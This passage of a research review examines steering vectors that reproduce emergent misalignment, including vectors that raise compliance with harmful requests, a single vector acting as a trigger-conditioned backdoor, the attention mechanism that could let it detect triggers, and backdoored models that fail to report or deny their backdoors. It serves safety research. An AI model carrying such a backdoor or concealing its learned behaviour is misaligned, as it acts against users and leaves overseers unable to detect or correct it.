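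This is good evidence that these extracted vectors were poor replacements for the adapters. It is weaker evidence about steering vectors in general, because the researchers tried only four layers and didn't train a vector directly. Wu and colleagues found that trained vectors clearly outperformed extracted ones on other concepts.

Drake and Eberstadt got better results with a single direction by extracting it differently. They took a fine-tuned model's average activations on misaligned answers, subtracted its average activations on aligned ones, and added the resulting direction to another version of Qwen2.5 32B that had the same pretraining but not the same fine-tuning. They chose that version because steering the base model, which hasn't been trained as an assistant, mostly made it incoherent.

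In their largest run, 3.55% of answers were misaligned when the model was steered with the direction, compared with 0.55% without steering, 0.90% with a random direction of the same length and 0.38% with a sentiment-related direction. Across three fine-tuning seeds, the average was 2.83%, against about 1.1% for random directions. They excluded a fourth seed because its model gave too few misaligned answers to extract a direction, so the average covers only seeds where the fine-tuning had worked.

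The direction produced a misalignment rate of about 3%, close to the 3.41% that the insecure-code adapter reached on the instruct model (the version trained as an assistant). With 0.55% as the baseline, the direction recovered roughly 80–105% of the adapter's effect. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different runs.

One direction can produce about as many misaligned answers as an adapter, but it also makes many other answers incoherent. In the largest run, 3.55% of all answers and 4.92% of coherent answers were misaligned, which means about 28% of the answers were incoherent. When Drake and Eberstadt compared adapters of different ranks, only 8% of the answers at rank 32 were incoherent.

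They also tested how much a misaligned model depends on its own direction, this time using a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time. Removing the direction from the activations in a group of layers reduced this to 9.8% without making the model less coherent. Removing a random direction had no such effect. Almost half of the misaligned answers remained, so the fine-tuned model has other ways to produce them, even though a single direction can produce misaligned answers by itself.

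### A steered model that beats the fine-tune

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects, in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code, ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same coding requests, and averaged the differences in the residual stream to get a steering vector. The steered model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned model on both of their tests, StrongREJECT (313 forbidden requests) and HEx-PHI (300 harmful instructions). Unlike the eight open-ended questions, which they did not use, these tests measure whether a model agrees to help with something harmful.

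Their main comparison also steers four layers of the 27B model, not one. These are the percentages of coherent, harmful answers on StrongREJECT for four of their six models:

| Model | Original | Fine-tune | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

For Qwen3.5 27B, the recovery ratio is about 118% on StrongREJECT and 123% on HEx-PHI, where the fine-tune scored 28.7% and the steered model 35.3%. But the StrongREJECT difference is only 11 answers out of 313, which could easily be chance. In another of the paper's experiments, what appears to be the same steering setup scores 33.6% on StrongREJECT, 10 points higher. This unexplained gap is larger than the steered model's lead over the fine-tune.

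On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original models, so the fine-tune had no harmful effect for the vectors to reproduce. The vectors had an effect that the fine-tune did not, which makes them interesting as a safety risk but not as a replacement for the fine-tune.

The steering is also much stronger than the fine-tune's own average effect. Cao and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 3 and added one at each of layers 22 to 25. These additions accumulate. Ignoring how the layers in between respond, the total change after layer 25 is

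$$3\,(v_{22}+v_{23}+v_{24}+v_{25}) \approx 12\,v_{25}$$

if the four vectors are similar. The fine-tune's own average change at that point is just $v_{25}$, because the difference at layer 25 already includes everything from the layers below. The steered model therefore gets a push perhaps 12 times as large. It's not surprising that this can produce more harmful answers, and it doesn't mean that the vectors capture everything the fine-tune does.

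A control shows that the harmful answers depend on the vector's direction. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on secure code, extracted vectors the same way, and added them at the same layers and strength. The steered model gave no harmful answers on either test, and nearly all its answers were coherent.

The secure-code fine-tune, however, gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests and 15.0% of the HEx-PHI ones, about half the insecure-code fine-tune's effect. Fine-tuning on harmless data apparently weakened the model's refusals too, and the extracted vectors didn't reproduce this at all. So a high score on these tests doesn't have to come from learning a harmful trait.

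Refusing harmful requests and giving aligned answers to ordinary questions are separate behaviors. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice and reproduced emergent misalignment on the eight questions, but saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT. Dunefsky's anti-refusal vector probably affects refusal more than it affects answers to ordinary questions. It was trained to make the model go along with a harmful request, and it caused much less misalignment on ordinary questions than the malicious-code vectors did.

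The results from Cao and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that extracted vectors can make a model comply with harmful requests, but they don't show how much of the broader misalignment the vectors recover.

### More strength, less coherence

In all these experiments, there is a trade-off between steering strength and coherence. Cao and colleagues measured it most clearly in a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, where they steered the first 16 layers. At strength 1, every StrongREJECT answer was coherent and only one was harmful. The share of coherent, harmful answers rose to 8.6% at strength 2 and 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at strength 3 and zero at strength 5.

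The fall in harmful answers at high strength coincides with a loss of coherence, so it doesn't show that the model became safer. At strength 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At strength 5, only four were coherent. Harmful answers made up 37% of all answers at strength 2.5 and a smaller share at strength 3, but they made up 63% of the coherent answers at strength 3. Readers need to know how many answers were coherent to interpret either percentage.

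The result at strength 1 fits the single-layer adapters, where the extracted vectors needed multipliers of 20 to 150. Extracted vectors do very little at roughly the size of the fine-tune's own average change. The fine-tuned models give harmful answers with a much smaller average change than the scaled-up vectors make, presumably because they can adjust it to the prompt. However, Cao and colleagues extracted their vectors from coding requests, and the fine-tune may change the activations more on other prompts.

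The choice of layers matters as much as steering strength. In a comparison of layers, steering layers 22 to 25 gave 33.6%, while shifting down one layer, to 21 to 24, gave 14.4%. Steering only layers 24 and 25 gave 0.3%. The first layer was the only one tested alone in this model, and its score isn't reported. In the smaller Qwen3.5 9B, steering just two layers gave 19.8%, more than the fine-tune's 13.4%.

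The result also depends on how researchers reduce many activation differences to one vector. When Cao and colleagues kept only the leading direction of the differences, with the length unchanged, the model gave no harmful answers. When they kept ten directions, still combined into one vector per layer, 13.4% of its answers were harmful. So the largest change from fine-tuning on code is not the one that makes the model harmful, and extracting a vector from the first principal component, as researchers did for risk, could miss the trait entirely.

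Much of the disagreement between the experiments therefore comes from differences in method. Dunefsky trained vectors and saw a general but incomplete effect. Vectors extracted from the single-layer adapters worked only with a large loss of coherence. Cao and colleagues steered strongly at several layers and used a test that rewards compliance. Nobody has trained one vector on the full insecure-code dataset, at the best of many layers, and compared it with the fine-tune on the eight questions at equal coherence. For risk, the vector did best in this kind of test.

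### Do different fine-tunes share a direction?

If misalignment were one direction, a vector from any harmful fine-tune might replace the vectors from all the others. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (June 2025) found very similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned on different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

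Li and colleagues found that only some kinds of training data produce similar directions. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. To test whether format caused the difference, the researchers kept the content of some datasets but changed the format, for example by presenting medical advice as a programming exercise. Data in the form of code caused about half as much misalignment on average as data in the form of advice.

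In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own bad-medical-advice direction lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Removing a direction can evidently reduce harm in one fine-tune and increase it in another.

High cosines can also be misleading because two vectors can look alike just by having large components along the directions in which activations vary most. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The cosine between the directions for bad financial advice and for dangerous sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest corrected cosine for any pair of datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, while directions from repeated fine-tunes on the same code had cosines of 0.75–0.84. The kinds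 of misalignment seem to overlap somewhat, but not to share a single direction.

### A fragile effect to reproduce

A vector also has to match which prompts get harmful answers from a fine-tuned model, not just how many do. Li and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 ordinary user prompts. The closer a prompt's activations in the original model were to those of the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Telling the original model to act evil also produced harmful answers, but their harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance.

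Nobody seems to have checked whether a steering vector's harmful answers vary with distance from the training data, as the fine-tune's do. If they don't, the vector would be acting more like an instruction to be evil than like the fine-tune, even if the overall rates of harmful answers were the same.

Small changes in wording also have large effects. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight questions, making 200 variants per question. Across these variants, the average harmfulness score (0 to 100) had a spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. With only eight fixed questions, a vector could appear better or worse than a fine-tune just because of how the questions end.

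Differences in answer length can also distort results. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 safe examples seemed to make the model aligned again, and further training on risky advice couldn't undo this. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Researchers who compare vectors from harmful and harmless datasets should therefore check that the answers have similar lengths, or the vectors may reflect length as well as harm.

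### The missing test of self-description

All these experiments measure behavior. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether a vector that makes a model broadly misaligned also makes it describe itself as misaligned. Such a test would have a clear effect to reproduce, since Vaugrante and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the self-rated misalignment of GPT-4.1 models from 0.04 to 0.53.

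The closest evidence is indirect. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a trained vector can make a model call its code insecure, but that doesn't show whether the model considers itself harmful in general. Dunefsky's vectors made the model mention power when asked about its wish, so the model was describing itself but not judging whether its values are good or bad.

The self-rating test would be easy to run on a steered model. Vaugrante and colleagues asked their models to choose between two labels, give a number, use a rating scale, or answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, with each language standing for a trait. The results depended on the format, so they averaged all four. A test of a vector would also need all four, since the vector might change the numbers a model gives without changing which label it chooses.

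The choice of dataset would matter too. In the GPT-4.1 experiments, models trained on false trivia scored 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves 0.62, while models trained on insecure code scored 0.39 and rated themselves 0.36. The gap was wider when researchers asked what the models would prefer to do in hypothetical situations, with the trivia models scoring 0.92 for harmful intentions and the code models 0.19. Most steering experiments have used code, so a vector has less self-description to recover.

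Insecure code is an especially awkward test case in Qwen. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, the insecure-code fine-tune of Qwen2.5 32B gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65% of the questions, yet always chose the description of an aligned AI as its own. When it had to pick its own answer from a pair, it recognized 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones. A vector that made Qwen behave harmfully and still call itself aligned would therefore be reproducing this fine-tune correctly. Risky financial advice would be a better test, because the model fine-tuned on it nearly always identified with the misaligned AI and recognized 99% of its harmful answers.

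In a preliminary experiment from the same paper, the researchers computed two directions in each fine-tuned model, one from harmful and harmless answers and the other from self-ratings at the misaligned and aligned ends of the scale. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. This does not rule out a single vector for both behavior and self-description, because the directions came from very different tasks and the self-rating answers were often just a label or a number. The self-rating direction may partly represent the answer the model is about to give instead of the reason for it.

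A vector can also affect both harmful behavior and self-ratings without pointing along either direction at the layer where it is added, because later layers can turn one change into several. Since the two directions are perpendicular, a vector for harmful behavior may not change self-ratings, so this has to be tested by adding the vector and asking the model to rate itself.

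## Backdoors: how a constant vector can respond to a trigger

Wang and colleagues trained a single steering vector in Gemma 3 12B that makes the model take risks when a trigger is present and play it safe otherwise. This is surprising because the vector is the same for every prompt, while a backdoored model's behavior has to depend on the trigger.

### One vector, two behaviors

The triggers were the four system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) that Betley and colleagues used. The researchers trained the model to choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe option when it was absent. They added the vector only at the last token before the answer, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger.

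The vector and the adapter both reached about 1.0 accuracy on held-out examples in the training format. A vector that always pushed the model toward risk would fail on every example without the trigger, so the steered model must be responding to the trigger. The earlier interim report mentions good accuracy for only "a few" of the triggers.

In the task Betley and colleagues used, the model should behave as usual when the trigger is absent. Validation accuracy was much worse when the researchers switched to this design, and the interim report doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that "choose the safe option" is a simple rule, while behaving as usual means reproducing all the original model's choices, including those where it only slightly preferred one option. The near-perfect accuracy therefore applies only to the version where the model should choose the safe option when the trigger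 is absent.

### How attention could detect the trigger

Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector works by changing where the last token attends. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query $q$ with each key $k_j$ to get a score $s_j$, turns the scores into weights $\omega_j$ that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values $\nu_j$:

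$$s_j = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \omega_j\,\nu_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head. Suppose a steering vector changes the query by a fixed amount $r$. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, work out what happens to the scores:

$$s_j' = s_j + \frac{r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The query changes by a constant, but the resulting change in each score depends on the key, which depends on the prompt. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention weights, so only differences between keys matter. If $r$ matches the keys at the trigger much better than it matches other keys, the head will attend to the trigger whenever it appears.

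Luo and colleagues added their vectors directly to the queries. In Gemma, the vector enters at the output of an MLP block, and the query matrices of later heads turn it into a change in their queries. Because the vector enters only at the last token, the keys and values at the trigger are the same as in the original model. Wang and colleagues propose that some of these values already happen to point toward risk, so training only has to find a vector that directs attention to them.

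This is very unlikely to hold for any particular head, but about half of Gemma's layers come after layer 22, each with several heads, and training can use whichever ones happen to suit the task.

A toy example shows how large the effect can be. Take a prompt with ten tokens and equal scores, so that each token has a weight of 0.10. If the vector raises the trigger's score by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the trigger's weight becomes

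$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+9} \approx \frac{54.6}{63.6} \approx 0.86$$

If the trigger's value contributes 1 unit toward risk and the other values contribute nothing, the steering vector raises the head's contribution from 0.10 to 0.86. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches the changed query, so the weights stay at 0.10 and the head contributes nothing.

This explains the risky choices, but the model must also choose the safe option when there is no trigger. The same vector could cause this by adding a constant push toward safety through another route. If that push is 0.5 units, the net push is 0.36 toward risk with the trigger and 0.5 toward safety without it, so a constant vector can produce opposite choices.

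The effect is weaker in longer prompts. If 100 tokens have equal scores, raising the trigger's score by 4 gives it a weight of only 0.36. Real attention is much more concentrated than this. In contexts averaging about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, so only a few other tokens may score high enough to reduce the trigger's weight much.

The toy example also suggests that tokens similar to the trigger could set off the backdoor. If a prompt has no trigger but contains a token whose score rises by 3, that token gets a weight of 0.69, and it would set off the backdoor if its value also pointed toward risk. Testing the model on near-copies of the trigger would show whether this happens, but neither write-up includes such a test.

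### Other routes for the vector

Of the three things an attention head computes, the query is the natural place for a constant vector to produce conditional behavior. Adding the same vector to every key has no effect on the weights, as *DISCO* (2025) proves, because every score changes by the same amount. Adding the same vector $c$ to every value does change the output, but Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues show that the change doesn't depend on the attention pattern:

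$$\sum_j \omega_j(\nu_j + c) = \sum_j \omega_j\nu_j + c$$

The Gemma vector changes the key and value of only one token, so these results don't apply exactly. The attention weight on that token can vary between prompts, so the vector's effect may be conditional to some extent.

The MLP blocks are a more serious alternative. By layer 22, earlier layers may already have gathered information about the trigger at the last position. A later MLP block could respond to the combination of that information and the vector without any change in attention. In Gemma 3, the normalization after the MLP output also makes the vector's effect depend on the prompt.

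Steering doesn't always depend on attention patterns. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that a refusal vector lost only 8.83% of its effect on average when it was prevented from changing any attention scores. Whether the backdoor vector depends on them therefore has to be tested separately.

### Restoring the original queries

Wang and colleagues ran such a test by recording the last token's queries in the original model and inserting them into the steered model, from a chosen layer through the last one. When they replaced the queries at all layers, the vector could no longer change them, and the backdoor stopped working. They measured the backdoor's effect by the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers.

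The result is good evidence that the vector has to change the queries to work. It is weaker evidence that the changed queries detect the trigger, because the model also has to match the risky option to its letter, and the vector might need to change attention for that alone.

A simple control would be to restore the queries in a model steered with the unconditional risk vector, which has no trigger to detect. If that vector also stopped working, the original test would provide little evidence about backdoors. Neither write-up reports this control, and both describe their evidence as preliminary.

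The test also doesn't show which tokens the model attends to. A more direct test would measure how much attention the trigger's tokens receive with and without the vector. Researchers could also restore the original attention scores for those tokens only, or replace their values with values from neutral text. If the proposed explanation is right, either change should stop the risky choices while still letting the model pick the safe option.

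### Why didn't the models report their backdoors?

The backdoor controlled the models' behavior almost perfectly, but their self-descriptions didn't accurately reflect it. The researchers wrote ten versions of a question about whether the model had a backdoor and tried the possible answers in both orders. They compared the backdoored models with the original model and with a "decorrelated" control, trained on data where the trigger didn't predict the choice.

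The original model and the control both reported a backdoor more often than any of the backdoored models. In the later paper, the adapters and the vector both had lower average scores across the four triggers than the original model. Because the adapters failed too, the result doesn't show a limitation specific to vectors.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with Betley's design, the backdoored models reported a backdoor more often than the control, but no more often than the original model. The gap with the control suggests that the backdoored models' reports reflect something about the models themselves. But since backdoor training didn't raise the rate above the original model's, the gap could come entirely from the control's training, which may have made it less likely to report a backdoor.

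The original positive results came from larger models. According to Shen and colleagues, the models that could name their trigger after training with reversed examples were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The test was also fairly generous, because the model saw a response typical of the backdoor, was asked for a prompt that might have led to it, and passed if the trigger appeared anywhere in its answer.

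In the interim report, the researchers consider a bug, luck and model size as explanations for the failure in Gemma. They think the second experiment rules out a bug.

Luck is hard to rule out, because fine-tuning can shift answers to unrelated questions in arbitrary directions, and sometimes the shift will look like self-knowledge. If each of four backdoored models is equally likely to score above or below the original, all four will fall on the same side one time in eight. Models trained on nearly the same data and tested on the same ten questions will agree even more often. Luck could therefore explain both the positive result in GPT-4o and the negative one in Gemma.

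A commenter who seems to have worked on the original study offered another explanation. Having a backdoor sounds unsafe, so a model trained to be safe when no trigger is present may have learned to deny having a backdoor. This fits the first experiment well. If the questions contained no trigger, the model was in the situation where training had always rewarded the safe answer. The control, whose training did not link missing triggers to safe answers, reported a backdoor more often.

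The author replied that the models in the second experiment weren't trained to be safe without the trigger, and they still didn't report a backdoor more often than the original model. Denial can therefore explain why the first set of models scored below the original, but not why the second set didn't score above it.

However, the second set had also learned the backdoor much less well. Kutsyk and Zieliński show why this matters with a Qwen3 14B model that learned to switch to French after a trigger. They saved the model at five points in training and measured how much more French it produced with the trigger than without, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained a reporting adapter for each saved version. When the backdoor scored 0.26 or less, the model described its behavior correctly on at most 8% of prompts. Once the score reached 0.70, the model did so on more than 50%.

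Neither Gemma experiment is a clean test, because the first taught the backdoor well but also taught caution, and the second didn't teach caution but taught the backdoor poorly. The commenter suggested using a trait other than risk, such as short-sightedness, and including the trigger in the question. Including the trigger is especially worth trying if the vector works by directing attention to it, because the risky part of the vector's effect is then missing when the question has no trigger.

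### Does a larger model help?

Model size remains a plausible explanation, but later evidence is mixed. Shenoy and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters on several kinds of learned behavior, including backdoors. Without help, the models described their behavior less than 10% of the time at every size. Self-description therefore didn't improve with size in this range, which includes Gemma's 12 billion parameters. GPT-4o is probably much larger, so the result doesn't rule out an ability that appears only at that scale.

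Once the researchers added an adapter trained to produce reports, correct descriptions did rise with model size, from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest. Training a single vector to produce reports at layer 20 of the 14B model raised the overall rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the baseline. This figure covers eight kinds of behavior, so it doesn't show how much the vector helped with backdoors. But it suggests that a model of about Gemma's size can contain information about its behavior that it doesn't normally report.

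Shen and colleagues tested whether smaller models could name a trigger that was absent from the prompt. They trained backdoors into a 7B and an 8B model, sampled up to 200 guesses per prompt, and scored the best guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger. After ordinary backdoor training, both models scored 0. Adding reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042. The researchers attribute the low scores to the models' limited reasoning ability and the complexity of the backdoors. Their test was also stricter than the original one.

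They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They report that this improved the models' accuracy at naming their triggers by an average of 80% over baselines across five types of backdoor. Small models can therefore learn to name their triggers with training, whereas Betley and colleagues reported self-description without it. The reward depended on whether a guess set off the backdoor when attached to ten prompts, so a model could succeed by trial and error without knowing anything about its trigger at the start. The scores rose abruptly within a few training steps, which could mean that the model had gained access to stored knowledge or had just found a guess that worked.

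### What an average activation shift leaves out

Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested whether adding a fine-tune's average effect on activations makes a model better at describing itself. They ran ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned and original versions of Qwen3 14B and subtracted the original's average activations from the fine-tuned model's. The resulting vectors show how fine-tuning changes the model when nothing in the prompt calls for the learned behavior.

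They added these vectors back to the fine-tuned models at half strength in all 40 layers and asked 12 questions about the model's behavior. They also wrote the beginning of each answer, such as "Yes. Sometimes I respond in", to encourage disclosure. The table gives the change in the share of questions that produced at least one correct description.

| Learned behavior | When it appears | Change |
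|---|---|---|
| References to German nationalism and history | No trigger | +0.25 |
| Harmful advice | Mainly when the prompt concerns the sea or fish | −0.58 |
| False answers | With a particular system prompt | −0.08 |

With 12 questions, these changes amount to three more correct descriptions, seven fewer and one fewer. Only the descriptions of the behavior without a trigger improved. This makes sense given how the researchers extracted the vectors, because activations on ordinary prompts may contain little trace of a behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

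The logit lens supports this explanation. At layer 32, the top 100 tokens for the German vector included 12 related to the learned behavior, such as "Germany" and "Deutschland". The other two vectors had none. When the researchers instead extracted a vector from the harmful-advice model's own training prompts, 10 of the top 100 tokens concerned poison or fish, information that the average over ordinary prompts had missed.

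The large drop for harmful advice is harder to interpret. About 70% of that model's training examples were safe recipes, so the vector may have strengthened the model's normal, harmless behavior and made it less likely to confess. The backdoor was also weak. The model gave harmful answers to 8.8% of sea-related prompts and 2.9% of others. By comparison, the model trained on false answers was misaligned 24.7% of the time with its system prompt and 0.7% without it.

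These experiments added vectors at every layer of already fine-tuned models, so they don't test whether one vector can replace a fine-tune. In a separate experiment on the French backdoor, Kutsyk and Zieliński extracted a direction from the training data and also tried adding it at a single layer. The best result was a correct description in English on 8% of prompts, compared with 89% for their trained reporting adapter. Adding the direction more strongly at a later layer made the model answer in French 99.8% of the time.

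Even the reporting adapter, which was trained to describe the behavior, usually identified only the behavior and not the condition that triggers it. It often invented the condition, for example by claiming that the model switches language when a user greets it in Spanish.

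## Tests that separate self-description from word association

Kutsyk and Zieliński's reporting adapter shows that a model can confidently describe its own behavior and be wrong. A steered model that calls itself risk-seeking raises a different problem. The vector may indeed make it take risks, but the model may describe itself that way for an unrelated reason.

The vector could change the model's self-description in at least four ways. It could change an internal state, such as a preference for uncertain rewards, that the model uses both to choose gambles and to answer questions about itself. It could work by word association, making words like "bold" more likely whoever the question is about. It could also bias the format of the answer, for example toward "yes" or toward high numbers, which look like a preference for risk on any scale where 100 means risk-seeking. Finally, it could make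 the model more likely to describe itself at all, when it would normally reply that a language model has no personality.

These explanations predict different results on other questions:

| Explanation | Model rates itself for risk | Model rates a typical accountant for risk | Self-rating where 100 means risk-averse | Self-rating for tidiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Rises | Little change | Falls | Little change |
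| Word association | Rises | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Bias toward high numbers | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Readiness to report | Fewer refusals | Little change | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |

Real results will be less clear-cut, since a model might use its own preferences to predict other people's. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built separate vectors in a 7B model for acting altruistically and for expecting altruism from others. The expectation vectors changed the model's predictions about another player more than the vectors for its own behavior did, so the two kinds of vector are partly distinct. A vector that works through a shared cause may therefore change answers about other people somewhat, but less than answers about the model.

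The controls in the earlier experiments can't separate these explanations. A question without "you" can still reveal the model's own opinion of risk, and projecting one trait's vector out of another's doesn't show which words either vector promotes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the general problem "causal bypassing", Morris and Plunkett's term for when an intervention produces an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report is about.

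### Nine ways to build a risk vector

In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the same vector changes both what a model says about risk and what it does. They used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B, and extracted vectors in nine ways from four kinds of source:

- Two methods used instructions for a particular game, such as an order to turn over as many cards as possible.
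- Two used the model's own choices. The researchers showed it many versions of a game, sorted them by how much risk it would take, and contrasted its activations on the two halves.
- Three used descriptions of a risk-taking person, such as someone who seeks thrills and adventure.
- Two used broad personality profiles that never mention risk. They describe someone outgoing, curious and calm but also careless and disagreeable, because psychologists have found that people like this take more risks.

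In the card game, the model reads how many of the 32 cards are losing cards and what the payoffs are, then commits to a number of cards to turn over. The researchers took the model's probability for every possible number, rather than sampling an answer, and calculated the log-odds that it would turn over more than half the deck. They scored the balloon game the same way, using the number of pumps.

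Two questionnaires designed for people measured self-description. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about personality, such as "is talkative", none of which mention risk. DOSPERT lists 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income at the horse races, and the model rates how likely it would be to do each one.

The researchers added each vector at every token and at eight or nine layers in the middle of the model:

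$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell\,\hat v_\ell$$

Here $\hat v_\ell$ is the vector for layer $\ell$ scaled to length 1, $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They ran each test once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and called the difference between the two scores the swing.

They then compared each swing with those from eight random vectors in the same model, measuring the difference in standard deviations of the random swings. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the expected direction. They made this adjustment because some models respond more strongly to any vector. In the card game, the spread of effects was 9.8 times as large in the most responsive model as in the least responsive one before the adjustment, and 1.9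 times as large after it. On DOSPERT, the adjustment made the differences between models larger, so the pooled DOSPERT results are the least reliable.

These are the median effects in control standard deviations at strength 1:

| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Cases with a clear effect on behavior | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
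| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 0 of 24 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 0 of 16 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors derived from the model's own choices had a very large effect on its behavior and almost none on its self-description. Vectors derived from descriptions of a person had a very large effect on self-description and almost none on behavior. The two kinds were nearly perpendicular at every layer where the researchers added them, and combining them could move the model's reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions.

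The random vectors were probably shorter than the vectors they were compared with, because the formula gives every vector the same strength in units of $\sigma$ and activations usually vary less along a random direction than along a meaningful one. This difference in length would make the large effects in the table look somewhat larger than they are. It can't explain why descriptions of a risk-taker failed to change behavior, because longer random vectors would make that failure even clearer.

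Weak vectors do not explain why the descriptions failed. Even when Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength to 8, the average effect of these vectors on behavior never exceeded 1.3 control standard deviations. The effect of the own-choice vectors on behavior rose from 37 at strength 0.5 to a peak of 108 at strength 3, while their effect on the questionnaires stayed between 2 and 3.

The researchers also gave the models the same descriptions as ordinary prompts, which had a typical effect 11 times as large as steering at strength 1. Behavior still accounted for a median of only 15% of the combined effect on behavior and self-description, compared with 51% for the game instructions, so the gap between self-description and behavior isn't specific to steering. People show a similar gap. In a large study that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, people's answers to different risk questionnaires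 agreed with one another, but their behavior in risk games correlated only weakly with those answers or with their behavior in other games.

### High numbers and the tendency to agree

In both games, a larger number always means more risk, so a vector that just makes the model choose larger numbers would look like a vector for risk-taking. To test for this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve "shortcut" vectors for surface features such as quantity, answer format and agreement with a statement.

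The vector from an instruction to turn over many cards, which didn't mention risk, shifted results in the card game by 2.9 in log-odds, compared with 1.9 for the vector from an explicit order to take maximum risks. Quantity vectors also shifted the Big Five risk score by 0.11–0.29, compared with 0.15–0.44 for the vectors that were supposed to represent risk or personality. A control that kept the number at 12 and changed only the nouns, from cards to boxes, had no clear effect on any test.

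A general tendency to agree with statements is a problem for the questionnaires. In the Big Five Inventory, 16 of the 44 statements are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the trait score. A short calculation shows that this cancels only part of the tendency's effect, although Kocielnik and colleagues expect it to cancel all of it.

Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of agreeing with every statement by $\delta$. Openness has eight ordinary statements and two reversed ones, so its average score rises by $0.6\delta$. Extraversion and neuroticism each have five ordinary and three reversed statements, which gives $0.25\delta$. Agreeableness and conscientiousness have five and four, which gives about $0.11\delta$. The risk score adds openness and extraversion and subtracts the other three:

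$$0.6\delta + 0.25\delta - 0.11\delta - 0.11\delta - 0.25\delta \approx 0.38\delta$$

DOSPERT, a risk-taking questionnaire, has no reversed items, so a model that agrees more with everything will appear to have a more risk-taking personality. One result looks very much like this general tendency to agree. The researchers built a vector from answers the model gave while playing a bold, risk-seeking character. Those answers described someone spontaneous who avoids planning, yet the vector raised the model's scores on all five personality traits, including conscientiousness, and raised openness most. A vector for endorsing the questionnaire's own statements shifted the risk score by 0.56, more than any of the nine methods did.

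After the researchers projected all twelve shortcut directions, including agreement, out of the steering vectors, the vectors kept about 65% of their effect on the questionnaires, so the shortcuts don't fully explain that effect. When the researchers instead removed those directions from the model's activations while it answered, steering no longer changed self-description. Removing twelve random directions made almost no difference. But removing the shortcut directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted how the models give ratings rather than anything related to risk.

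### Do these results contradict the trained vectors?

Wang and colleagues trained a vector only on choices, and it changed self-description as much as fine-tuning did. Kocielnik and colleagues also derived vectors from choices, but these barely changed self-description.

The two kinds of vector probably represent different things. The trained vector came from many different scenarios in which the risky answer was always correct. To get an own-choice vector, the researchers compared versions of a game in which the same model took more or less risk. A model with a fixed attitude to risk will turn over more cards when fewer of them are losing ones, so this vector may partly represent how favorable the game is rather than a taste for risk. That would help explain why it had so little effect in the other game.

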